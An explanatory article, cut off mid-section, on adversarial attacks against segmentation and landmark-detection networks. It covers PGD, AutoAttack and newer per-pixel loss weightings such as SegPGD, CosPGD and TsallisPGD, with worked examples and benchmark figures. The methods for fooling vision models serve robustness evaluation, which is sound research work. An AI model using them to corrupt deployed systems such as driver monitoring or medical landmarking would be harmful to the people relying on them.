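# Adversarial robustness of semantic segmentation and landmark detection: how it is attacked, measured and compared with image classification

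## What do classifiers, segmentation models and landmark detectors predict, and what is an adversarial attack?

An adversarial attack on a computer vision model makes a small, deliberately computed change to an image so that the model's output becomes wrong. The change, called an adversarial perturbation, is usually too faint for a person to notice. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which give one label per image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on adversarial examples above 3,000.

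Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image, for instance to separate road from pavement in a street scene. Landmark detection predicts the coordinates of named points, such as the corner of an eye or a point on the jaw. Driver monitoring, face animation and some surgical planning from X-rays depend on it. Segmentation and landmark models use much the same neural networks as classifiers and are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks, but their different outputs change what an attacker has to do and what counts as a successful attack.

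### The outputs

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into a list of scores (logits), one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An attacker has only this one prediction to change, regardless of the image's size.

A segmentation model predicts a class for every pixel. For an image of width w and height h and a set of K classes, it returns w × h × K logits, and the highest of the K logits at each pixel gives that pixel's class. A 500 by 400 pixel image with 21 classes therefore requires 200,000 decisions and 4.2 million logits. According to Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, the main difficulty for an attacker is that one perturbation has to flip 100,000 or more pixel decisions at the same time, ideally within a few steps.

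A landmark detector returns K pairs of coordinates, where K now counts landmarks. Khabarlak and Koriashkina (2021), in *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications*, divide the neural methods for faces into direct regression, where the network outputs the coordinates themselves, and heatmap regression, where it outputs one map per landmark and the peak of the map marks the position. The target that a heatmap network learns for a landmark at (xᵢ, yᵢ) is typically a smooth bump:

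$$Y_i(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_i)^2+(y-y_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bump has height 1 at the landmark and fades with distance at a rate set by σ. Until its last step, a heatmap detector is therefore a dense prediction model, one with an output at every pixel, much like a segmentation network. The last step reduces each map to a point. If the detector simply picks the pixel with the highest value, a false peak slightly higher than the true one moves the prediction to the false peak, however far away it is. Some detectors use a less brittle rule. In the X-ray system that Yao, He and colleagues (2020) built and attacked in *Miss the Point*, the network also predicts the offset from each pixel to the landmark, and all pixels with a heatmap value of at least 0.6 vote on the position. With their σ of 40 pixels, about 5,000 pixels in a perfect heatmap vote.

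### What the attacker may do

A description of an attack must state what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The perturbation budget ε limits the change. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, ε is the most that any single pixel value may change. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image shift at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. The ℓ₂ norm instead limits the overall length of the perturbation, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others. Researchers choose budgets small enough that the correct answer should stay the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call robustness within such a budget necessary but not sufficient. A model may withstand every perturbation of up to 8/255 and still fail on a rotated or recoloured image.

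In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model repeatedly or prepare the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reported that a hardened classifier was 46% accurate under white-box attack and 64% accurate under black-box transfer on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Most robustness evaluations assume white-box access, because a weaker attacker makes the model look more robust than it is.

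An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack must cause a specific wrong output chosen by the attacker. For a classifier, the target is a class. For a segmentation model, it can be an entire false map, such as one that labels every pixel "sky". For a landmark detector, Yao and colleagues choose which points to move and where to move each one, and require the remaining points to stay where they were.

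### Projected gradient descent

The standard iterative attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ budget, its update is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x}L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the attacked image after t steps, y the correct answer and θ the model's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, not the size of the effect, so every value moves by the full step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge, and a final clip keeps all values within the valid range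 for an image.

For example, if a pixel has a value of 100, the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and the gradient points upwards each time, the value reaches 108 after four steps. A fifth step would make it 110, so the projection sets it back to 108. The attack starts from either the original image or a random point within the budget. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

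For a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance from the desired false output, and the plus sign becomes a minus. Yao and colleagues move landmarks this way, replacing the true heatmaps and offset maps with false ones. The attack can be adapted to segmentation by adding up the losses of all pixels, but cross-entropy is a poor choice of loss for that sum.

Because the loss surface is irregular, PGD might stop at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. It reached maxima that were far apart but had nearly equal loss. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. Their conjecture proved more accurate for the models they had trained than for many later defences.

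### Adversarial training

The same paper wrote the defence as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the perturbation δ within the budget that gives the highest loss for fixed weights. Training solves the outer minimum by finding weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, training runs a few PGD steps on each batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass through the network, so training with five steps takes several times as long as ordinary training.

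If the inner maximum were exact, a small worst-case loss would be a guarantee, but PGD only approximates that maximum. A network trained against a weak inner attack can learn to resist the perturbations that attack finds and still be vulnerable to others, so it is essential to test the finished model with a stronger attack.

### When has an attack succeeded?

A classifier's prediction for each image is either right or wrong. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 45 of those 90. The attack success rate is 50%, and the robust accuracy, the share of all images the model still labels correctly under attack, is 45%. Given the clean accuracy, here 90%, you can calculate either number from the other.

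Success is harder to define for an attack on a segmentation model than for one on a classifier. An attack may flip 30% of the pixels in one image and 80% in another, and calling either a success requires a threshold. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, describe a family of attacks that needs such a threshold by construction. These attacks look for the smallest perturbation that does a set amount of damage, whereas PGD looks for the most damage within a set perturbation budget. For a classifier, the required damage is one wrong label, but one of the segmentation attacks requires 99% of pixels to be wrong. By that standard, an attack that makes 98% of the pixels wrong in every image has a success rate of zero. The share of wrong pixels also doesn't fully measure how bad the error is, since the 2% of a street scene that shows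 a pedestrian may matter more than all of the sky.

An attack on a landmark detector shifts points by some distance, so whether it succeeds depends on the tolerance. A 3 mm shift counts as a success if the tolerance is 2 mm and as a failure if it is 4 mm. The detector also makes small errors without an attack, so a point may lie outside the tolerance for reasons unrelated to the perturbation. A targeted attack aims to move chosen points close to false locations while keeping the others near their original positions, and an average over all points would mix these two goals. For both segmentation and landmark detection, it is more informative to report how much of the output remains correct at a given perturbation budget, alongside the same figure for clean images.

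The usual measures are these:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | Correct pixels divided by all pixels | 150,000 right out of 200,000: 75% |
| Intersection over union (IoU) of a class | Correctly labelled pixels of the class, divided by all pixels that belong to it or that the model assigns to it | A cat covers 100 pixels; the model finds 80 and wrongly adds 20 others: 80/120 = 67% |
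| Mean IoU (mIoU) | Average of the IoU over classes | 67% for "cat", 95% for "background": 81% |
| Mean radial error (MRE) | Average distance between predicted and reference positions | Errors of 1, 2 and 6 mm: 3 mm |
| Successful detection rate (SDR) | Share of landmarks within a stated distance of the reference | The same errors with a limit of 2 mm: 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Normalised mean error (NME) | Average distance divided by a reference length, such as the distance between the eyes | Average error of 3 pixels, eyes 60 pixels apart: 5% |

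Pixel accuracy and IoU can differ sharply. If a cat fills 1% of an image and the model labels everything "background", pixel accuracy is 99%, but the IoU of "cat" is zero and the mIoU is just under 50%. The mIoU also depends on whether it is computed over the pooled pixels of the whole test set or averaged over images.

The mean radial error, by contrast, is sensitive to a few large mistakes. If 18 of 19 landmarks are 1 mm off and the other is 60 mm off, the mean is 4.1 mm, even though nearly every landmark is close to its correct position. Yao and colleagues therefore also report the median. Normalising the error is useful for photographs of faces, where an error of 3 pixels is trivial in a close-up but serious for a face at the back of a crowd.

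### The datasets

Work on segmentation often uses three datasets. PASCAL VOC consists of everyday photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Cityscapes contains street scenes photographed from a car, mostly in German cities. ADE20K covers indoor and outdoor scenes, usually with 150 classes, and is the hardest of the three. Evaluations differ in which pixels they count. Many leave out the background, but an attacker has no reason to avoid it, so Croce, Singh and Hein train and attack their models with the background as a separate class. On Cityscapes, Halmosi and colleagues follow earlier work and mask out the unlabelled "void" pixels during training.

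For landmark detection, the ISBI 2015 dataset contains 400 cephalometric radiographs, which are side-view X-rays of the head. Two doctors marked 19 anatomical points on each. One pixel is 0.1 mm, so the strictest official tolerance, 2 mm, is 20 pixels on the original image and just under 7 on the reduced image that Yao and colleagues give their network. On clean images from the first of the two test sets, that network has a mean radial error of 1.24 mm and places 84.84% of points within 2 mm. The face dataset 300W combines several older collections, using the same 68 landmarks throughout, and errors on it are divided by the distance between the eyes.

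### How classification settled on a standard test

Robust accuracy under any attack is only an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may succeed where that one failed. If the attack is badly tuned, the bound can be far too high. This problem undermined much of the work on classifiers for several years, as researchers tested their own defences, usually with PGD, and others later broke them. One common cause was gradient masking, which *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes as a defence that hides gradients without removing the underlying vulnerability.

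Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD itself. Its fixed step size is rarely the right one. Also, when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They found a published CIFAR-10 defence for which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all its logits by a constant made the attack work again without changing any predictions.

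Their replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves the user nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step, halve it when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio, whose basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, the loss is −0.5, and it is still −0.5 if one multiplies all three by a thousand, so inflated confidence no longer protects the model. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The other two components are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, which needs no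 gradients and so gives some protection against gradient masking. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

The RobustBench leaderboard made AutoAttack routine. It fixes the budgets (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 for the larger ImageNet photographs) and accepts results from other attacks when they lower a model's score. It excludes models with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop inside the prediction, because AutoAttack cannot test them fairly. In an early copy of the RobustBench table, from about November 2020, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust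 accuracy. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy, close to the original claim, while four defences from 2019 and 2020 scored below 2%. The best entry reached 65.87%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the best robust accuracy was 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Both results come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network's internal features after training. The robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 record holder labels 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Bunzel also notes that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, which may reflect a drop in submissions as much as a slowdown in the field.

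*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool. But Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, find that comparisons between attacks often rely on unverified code and unequal computing budgets. They built a separate benchmark, AttackBench, to rank the implementations. The four RobustBench tracks that Bunzel analysed all concern image classification.

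## Why do attacks designed for classifiers fall short on segmentation models, and what replaced them?

The first large tests of segmentation models used classification attacks almost unchanged. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017) tested eight architectures on PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes with FGSM and short iterative versions of it. The most powerful attack pushed each pixel's prediction towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. It took two steps at a budget of 1/255, ten at 8/255 and 36 at 32/255, and each step changed the pixel values by 1/255.

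The models lost much of their accuracy, but not all of it. Arnab and colleagues reported the IoU ratio, the IoU on attacked images divided by the IoU on clean ones. For DeepLab v2, a network that processes each image at three scales, the ratio at 8/255 was 53.1% after FGSM and 21.5% after the ten-step attack. By comparison, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has no robust accuracy at that budget under AutoAttack.

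Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) say in *TsallisPGD* that this early work led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models are inherently more robust than classifiers. This is a little unfair, because Arnab and colleagues used "inherently more robust" to compare segmentation networks that have residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) with older VGG-type segmentation networks. But the belief is understandable given large remainders like 53.1%.

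### Early signs that the attacks were weak

Some of the 2017 results pointed to a problem with the attacks. Every model lost at least 9% of its IoU at a budget of 0.25/255, which is too small to change most pixel values once they are rounded to whole numbers. On Cityscapes, FGSM at large budgets did more damage than the iterative attack, even though the iterative attack searches a much larger space. Arnab and colleagues suspected that a property of the dataset was the cause, but the iterative attack may also have been optimizing a poor objective.

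They demonstrated the effect of a weak attack themselves when they tested defences. If a network recompresses each image as a JPEG of random quality, or blurs it slightly, a perturbation computed without knowledge of that step loses most of its effect. Arnab and colleagues then gave the attacker this knowledge by averaging the gradient over random draws of the transformation τ:

$$x^{t+1}=\operatorname{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\nabla_{x}L(f(\tau(x^{t})),y_{\text{least likely}})\right]\right)$$

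JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attack computes the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. With ten draws per step, JPEG and blur still helped marginally, and random colour changes didn't help at all. Arnab and colleagues also found that networks with conditional random fields, a component that makes neighbouring labels consistent, resisted untargeted attacks better. They compared this effect to gradient masking, which had previously misled researchers studying classification.

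Processing an image at several scales had a similar effect. A perturbation computed on the half-size image did not reduce the IoU of DeepLab v2's full-size branch, and one computed at full size left the half-size branch with 96.9% of its IoU. Attacking all three scales together reduced the whole network to the 21.5% given above.

PSPNet was the most accurate network on clean images, but the multiscale DeepLab v2 had a higher IoU under attack at every budget. E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was about as robust as Dilated-Net, with 512.6 MB. These comparisons are less certain than they looked because they rest on few attack steps, and using more steps can reverse an ordering. *CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) reports that PSPNet looked more robust than DeepLabV3, a successor of DeepLab v2, after three steps of a stronger attack, but less robust after five or more.

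### Do many outputs protect a model?

Mao and colleagues made a theoretical case that they do in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* (2020). The underlying argument is about averaging. For a small perturbation of fixed ℓ₂ length, the greatest change in the loss is proportional to the length of the loss gradient. If the loss is an average over M outputs, its gradient is the average of M separate gradients, and these partly cancel out when they point in different directions. If each has length g and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, then

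$$\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}g_i\right\|_2=g\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(M-1)\rho}{M}}$$

With 200,000 pixels and unrelated gradients (ρ = 0), the average gradient is 447 times shorter than a single pixel's, seemingly too small to help an attacker much. But an average cosine of only 0.01 reduces that factor from 447 to 10, and there is no protection if all the gradients point in the same direction. Neighbouring pixels share most of the network's internal features, so their gradients are probably related.

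The argument also concerns only one small step on the average loss, while real attacks take many steps and can use a different loss. Croce and colleagues attacked an ordinary PASCAL VOC model that labels 93.4% of pixels correctly. With 300 steps and a better loss, they reduced its pixel accuracy to 5.9% using a perturbation budget of only 1/255, so any protection the model got from its many outputs was not enough to stop the attack.

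### What summed cross-entropy rewards

The obvious way to adapt PGD to segmentation is to add up the cross-entropy of all pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient of the sum with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x\sum_a L(u_a,y_a)=\sum_a\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_{ak}}\,\nabla_x u_{ak}$$

where u_ak is the logit of class k at pixel a. The term ∇ₓu_ak describes how the image affects that logit. The term ∂L/∂u_ak depends only on the loss and the current prediction, and it determines how strongly the pixel pulls on the shared perturbation.

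For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to logit k is p_k, the predicted probability of class k, minus 1 if k is the true class y. The squared length of this logit gradient is therefore (1 − p_y)² plus the squares of all the other probabilities. Those others add up to 1 − p_y. Their squares have the smallest sum when all are equal, and because no probability exceeds 1, the squares cannot add up to more than the probabilities themselves. Croce and colleagues obtain the bounds

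$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2\;\le\;\|\nabla_u L_{\mathrm{CE}}\|_2^2\;\le\;(1-p_y)^2+(1-p_y)$$

Both bounds rise as p_y falls. The more confidently wrong a pixel is, the more it influences the next step.

With two classes, the lower bound is exact and the logit gradient has length √2(1 − p_y). A pixel that is still correct, with a true-class probability of 0.9, has a gradient of length 0.14, while one that is already wrong, with a true-class probability of 0.01, has a gradient of length 1.40. The attacker gains nothing from the wrong pixel, yet it has ten times the influence of the correct one. If the two push an input value in opposite directions and are otherwise equal, the wrong pixel determines the direction in which the value moves. It would even outweigh nine correct pixels, since 9 × 0.14 is less than 1.40. The imbalance remains with more classes. With the 21 classes of PASCAL VOC, the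 bounds put the gradient length between 0.10 and 0.33 for the correct pixel and between 1.01 and 1.40 for the wrong one.

A classifier makes only one prediction per image, so the gradient of the attack's loss comes from that prediction alone. PGD uses only the sign of this gradient, so multiplying the loss by a large or small positive weight doesn't change the step. In segmentation, PGD sums the gradients from all pixels before taking the sign, so the pixels' relative weights affect the step.

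Agnihotri and colleagues show this consequence in DeepLabV3's predicted maps after 40 steps of PGD. The attack had changed the predicted labels across most of an image to a single class that was also present in the true map. The region that belonged to that class was still labelled correctly, and the attack could keep raising the loss elsewhere without changing that region's labels.

### Early remedies

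Researchers had found part of the solution by 2017. Xie and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), introduced dense adversary generation (DAG). This attack chooses a wrong class y′ for every pixel and moves the image along

$$r=\sum_{a\in T}\left(\nabla_x u_{a,y'_a}-\nabla_x u_{a,y_a}\right)$$

where T contains only the pixels that the model still labels correctly, updated at each step. Once a pixel flips, it leaves the sum. Each remaining pixel also has equal weight at the level of its logits, regardless of how confident the model is. In the two-pixel example, the correct pixel would get 1.41 (the length of a vector with entries 1 and −1) and the wrong one 0. DAG did not work within a fixed ℓ∞ budget, though, and the restriction to unflipped pixels did not become standard in budgeted attacks.

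Cissé, Adi and colleagues took aim at the metric in *Houdini* (2017). An attacker who wants to lower the IoU cannot follow its gradient, because IoU stays constant until a pixel flips and then jumps. Houdini multiplies the task's own error measure ℓ by a smooth factor:

$$L_{H}=P_{\gamma\sim N(0,1)}\left[g(x,y)-g(x,\hat y)<\gamma\right]\cdot\ell(\hat y,y)$$

The function g scores a complete output, y is the correct output and ŷ is the predicted one. The factor is the probability that the gap between their scores is below a random draw from a normal distribution. It changes gradually with the image, so the attack can calculate which direction to change the image in. The error measure scales the result by how bad the mistake is.

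### Changing the weight of each pixel

Most later proposals keep the direction of the cross-entropy gradient at each pixel and multiply it by a factor that depends on the prediction. *SegPGD* (2022), by Gu, Zhao and colleagues, uses one factor for correct pixels and another for wrong ones. At step t of T, with λ(t) = (t − 1)/2T, the loss at a pixel is

$$L_{\mathrm{SegPGD}}=\begin{cases}(1-\lambda(t))\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}&\text{if the pixel is still correct}\\ \lambda(t)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}&\text{if it is already wrong}\end{cases}$$

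At the first step, only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step, the two factors are almost equal, and the attack is practically ordinary PGD. Wrong pixels have to be brought back in because a perturbation that ignores them may restore their correct labels while it flips others. The schedule does this quickly. In a 100-step attack, the wrong pixel from the example outweighs the correct one again from step 20. SegPGD still converges faster than PGD and to a better result, although effective attacks on segmentation take many steps, as the SegPGD paper acknowledges.

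CosPGD, the attack that Agnihotri and colleagues propose, replaces the two fixed groups with a continuous weight. It converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function and takes the cosine between that vector p and the correct answer e_y, a vector with a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere:

$$L_{\mathrm{CosPGD}}=\cos(p,e_y)\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}=\frac{p_y}{\|p\|_2}\,L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

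The cosine is 0.99 for the example's correctly classified pixel and 0.01 for the misclassified one. If the attack treats the cosine as a fixed factor at each step, the gradient lengths become 0.14 and 0.014, so the correctly classified pixel now has ten times the influence of the other.

Because a small change in the prediction changes the cosine only slightly, CosPGD avoids the jumps that SegPGD makes whenever a pixel switches between correct and wrong. On DeepLabV3, Agnihotri and colleagues found that the gradient reversed direction less often over 100 steps with CosPGD than with PGD or SegPGD. At a budget of 8/255, PGD lowered the mIoU to 6.79%, SegPGD to 2.69% and CosPGD to almost zero. The difference is clearest with few steps. On SegFormer, a transformer-based network trained on ADE20K, CosPGD reached an mIoU of 0.00% in ten steps, while SegPGD still left 0.05% after 100. For an undefended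 model at this budget, CosPGD mainly saves computing time, because all three attacks bring the mIoU close to zero.

### Beyond class labels

The weights in SegPGD require every pixel to be either right or wrong, but other dense prediction tasks have no such division. Optical flow, for instance, is the motion of each pixel between two video frames, and an estimate can be off by any distance. CosPGD can be applied to these tasks because a cosine can be computed for any pair of vectors. Agnihotri and colleagues pass both the output and the reference through a softmax before comparing them. In a targeted attack, they weight each pixel by one minus the cosine, so pixels far from the target count most.

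In tests on RAFT, an optical flow network, the attacks aimed to make it predict no motion anywhere. CosPGD brought the predictions closer to this target than PGD did on both datasets tested. On one version of the Sintel dataset, the average distance to the target fell to 1.55 pixels. On a street scene, the outline of a tree was still visible in the predicted motion after 40 steps of PGD, but CosPGD removed it. CosPGD also did more damage than PGD to NAFNet, a network that sharpens blurred photographs.

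The weighting suits these tasks less well than it suits segmentation. A softmax's output doesn't change when the same amount is added to all its inputs. If the softmax runs over the two components of a motion vector, as the formula indicates, a motion of 10 pixels in both directions gives the same output as no motion, one half for each component. The cosine with the zero-motion target is then 1, so the attack gives that pixel no weight, even though its predicted motion is 14 pixels away from the target. The measured gains over PGD suggest that such cases don't dominate in practice.

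### Bounded and masked losses

Croce and colleagues looked for losses that solve the problem without a schedule. One is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With m as the midpoint of the prediction p and the correct answer e_y, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(e_y\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+e_y)$$

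where D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. Cross-entropy grows without limit as a pixel gets more wrong, but this loss cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Working through the derivative shows that its logit gradient is also a reweighted cross-entropy gradient, with the factor

$$\tfrac12\,p_y\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{p_y}\right)$$

The factor goes to zero as p_y does, so confidently wrong pixels automatically lose their influence on the attack. For the two example pixels, the lengths are 0.048 and 0.032, with the correct pixel's only slightly larger. This weighting would not help a classification attack, which has only one prediction to change. Croce and colleagues also note that in training, such a loss makes confident mistakes very hard to correct.

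Masked cross-entropy is simpler. It keeps the loss of pixels that are still correct and sets all others to zero:

$$L_{\mathrm{MCE}}=\mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_j u_j=y\right]\cdot L_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

This gives 0.14 and 0 in the example. The restriction is the same as DAG's, but with cross-entropy and an ℓ∞ budget. However, nothing keeps flipped pixels misclassified, so a pixel may return to its correct label, re-enter the loss, flip again and keep oscillating. The mask also makes the loss unreliable for any optimiser that uses it to set the step size, because each flipped pixel removes a term from the sum. Croce and colleagues therefore apply the mask only when they compute the gradient.

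A second masked loss targets the mIoU. The mIoU pools pixels from the whole test set, so an attack on a single image cannot optimise it directly. However, a class's IoU can never exceed the share of its pixels that the model labels correctly, because the IoU also counts false positives in its denominator. The mIoU therefore can never exceed the average of these shares over all classes. To lower this average, an attack can divide each pixel's loss by N_y, the number of pixels of its true class, which Croce and colleagues count in the training set to avoid using test data. On a robust PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, this balanced loss reduced the mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the plain masked loss, but left pixel accuracy higher, at 36.9% against 31.5%. The choice of loss therefore depends on whether the attacker wants to erase small classes or corrupt as much of the image as possible.

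Neither the Jensen-Shannon loss nor the masked loss was strongest at every perturbation budget. On the same model, Jensen-Shannon was slightly stronger at 4/255 (leaving 88.7% accuracy, against 89.2% for the masked loss), the two were practically equal at 8/255, and the masked loss was much stronger at 12/255 (31.5% against 38.6%). Croce and colleagues conjecture that at a large budget, flipped pixels lie far from the decision boundary and rarely flip back, so it makes sense to ignore them. They suggest that at a small budget, most flipped pixels stay close to the boundary, so an attack that ignores them may let them flip back.

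### TsallisPGD

TsallisPGD (May 2026) turns the choice of which pixels to favour into a single adjustable number, q. The Tsallis cross-entropy of a pixel is

$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is 1 − p_y, the total probability the model assigns to the wrong classes. For any q below 1, the loss has an upper limit of 1/(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to p_y is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p_y^(1−q), and the length of the logit gradient is multiplied by the same factor. The lower bound on that length is therefore proportional to p_y^(1−q)(1 − p_y).

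With q = 0, the factor is p_y. The correct pixel in the example gets 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.127 and the wrong one gets 0.01 × 1.40 = 0.014, which reverses their order under cross-entropy.

The expression p_y^(1−q)(1 − p_y) is small at both ends. It vanishes for pixels that are hopelessly wrong and for pixels that are almost certainly right, and in between it has one peak. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

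$$\frac{1-q}{p_y}=\frac{1}{1-p_y}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_y^{*}=\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The lower bound on the gradient length peaks at p_y = 0.75 for q = −2, at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 0 for q = 1. The bound equals the true gradient length only with two classes, so with more classes the true peak may be elsewhere. A lower q directs the attack to pixels where the model is more confident. No value of q helps with a pixel whose true-class probability is practically 1, because the factor 1 − p_y remains and is then almost 0. Cross-entropy fails on extremely confident classifiers for the same reason.

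Matyasko and colleagues tested six fixed values of q between −3 and 1 on one robust model per dataset, and no value was best in every case. On PASCAL VOC and ADE20K, the value that left the lowest accuracy was 0.5 at a budget of 4/255, 0 at 8/255 and −1 at 12/255. This agrees with the conjecture by Croce and colleagues, since a lower q puts less weight on misclassified pixels and does better as the budget grows. The Cityscapes results don't fit this pattern, because the best value rose from −2 at the smallest budget to −1 at the two larger ones.

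They therefore change q during the attack. They compared six linear schedules and chose the one with the best average rank on separate validation images, which moves q from −2 to 1. The attack begins with pixels that the model labels correctly and confidently, then moves to less certain ones, and ends with ordinary cross-entropy. Like SegPGD, it ends by giving misclassified pixels their full weight, but it reaches that point more gradually.

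The table compares the losses. The last column shows the robust PASCAL VOC model's pixel accuracy under each attack at 12/255, when Matyasko and colleagues ran all the attacks with the same optimiser and 300 steps.

| Loss | Factor applied to the cross-entropy gradient | Correct pixel (p_y = 0.9) | Wrong pixel (p_y = 0.01) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0.14 | 1.40 | 53.1% |
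| Jensen-Shannon | ½ p_y ln(1 + 1/p_y) | 0.048 | 0.032 | 38.4% |
| SegPGD | 1 − λ if correct, λ if wrong | 0.14 at first, 0.07 at the end | 0 at first, 0.70 at the end | 35.9% |
| CosPGD | p_y / ‖p‖ | 0.14 | 0.014 | 34.6% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 0.14 | 0 | 31.5% |
| Tsallis, q from −2 to 1 | p_y^(1−q) | 0.10 at first, 0.14 at the end | almost 0 at first, 1.40 at the end | 30.7% |

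Only the relative sizes within a row matter, because PGD discards the overall scale. The attack gets stronger down the table as the misclassified pixel loses influence, at least among the losses whose factors don't change over time.

The fixed-q results suggest that, despite their different formulas, the earlier losses can for many purposes be treated as particular settings of q. On this model and budget, q = 0.5 left 38.5% accuracy, almost the same as Jensen-Shannon. Setting q = 0 left 34.2%, close to CosPGD, and q = −1 left 31.5%, equal to masked cross-entropy. The matches are similar at the two smaller budgets and looser on Cityscapes.

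### How much comes from the loss, and how much from the optimiser?

An attack consists of a loss and a procedure for maximising it, and published comparisons have often changed both at once. Using 300 steps of CosPGD on the robust PASCAL VOC model at 12/255, Croce and colleagues measured 56.6% accuracy, while Matyasko and colleagues measured 34.6%.

Croce and colleagues ran CosPGD and SegPGD on plain PGD with a fixed step size, which they tuned for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to others, including 12/255. They ran their own losses on APGD, the version of PGD from AutoAttack that adjusts its step size, and also reduced the budget in stages. They had noticed that attacks sometimes got stuck at the intended budget but succeeded at larger ones, so their attack spends 30% of its steps at twice the intended budget, 30% at one and a half times, and the last 40% at the intended budget.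 After each reduction, it moves the perturbation back within the new budget and continues from there. For the same total number of steps, this beat both a single long run and several restarts in almost every case.

Matyasko and colleagues gave every loss this improved optimiser, which accounts for part of the gap. The implementation of CosPGD also differed. Croce and colleagues had no code for the attack, so they rebuilt it from the paper and from correspondence with its inventors. Their version computes the cosine from sigmoids of the logits, which convert each logit separately, instead of a softmax. Suppose a wrong pixel has a logit of 5 for the true class and 9.6 for a false one. With a softmax, the probability of the true class is 0.01, and so is the CosPGD weight. With sigmoids, both values are close to 1 and the weight is 0.70, so the confidently wrong pixel keeps most of its influence.

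Agnihotri and colleagues ran both versions on this model with APGD, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

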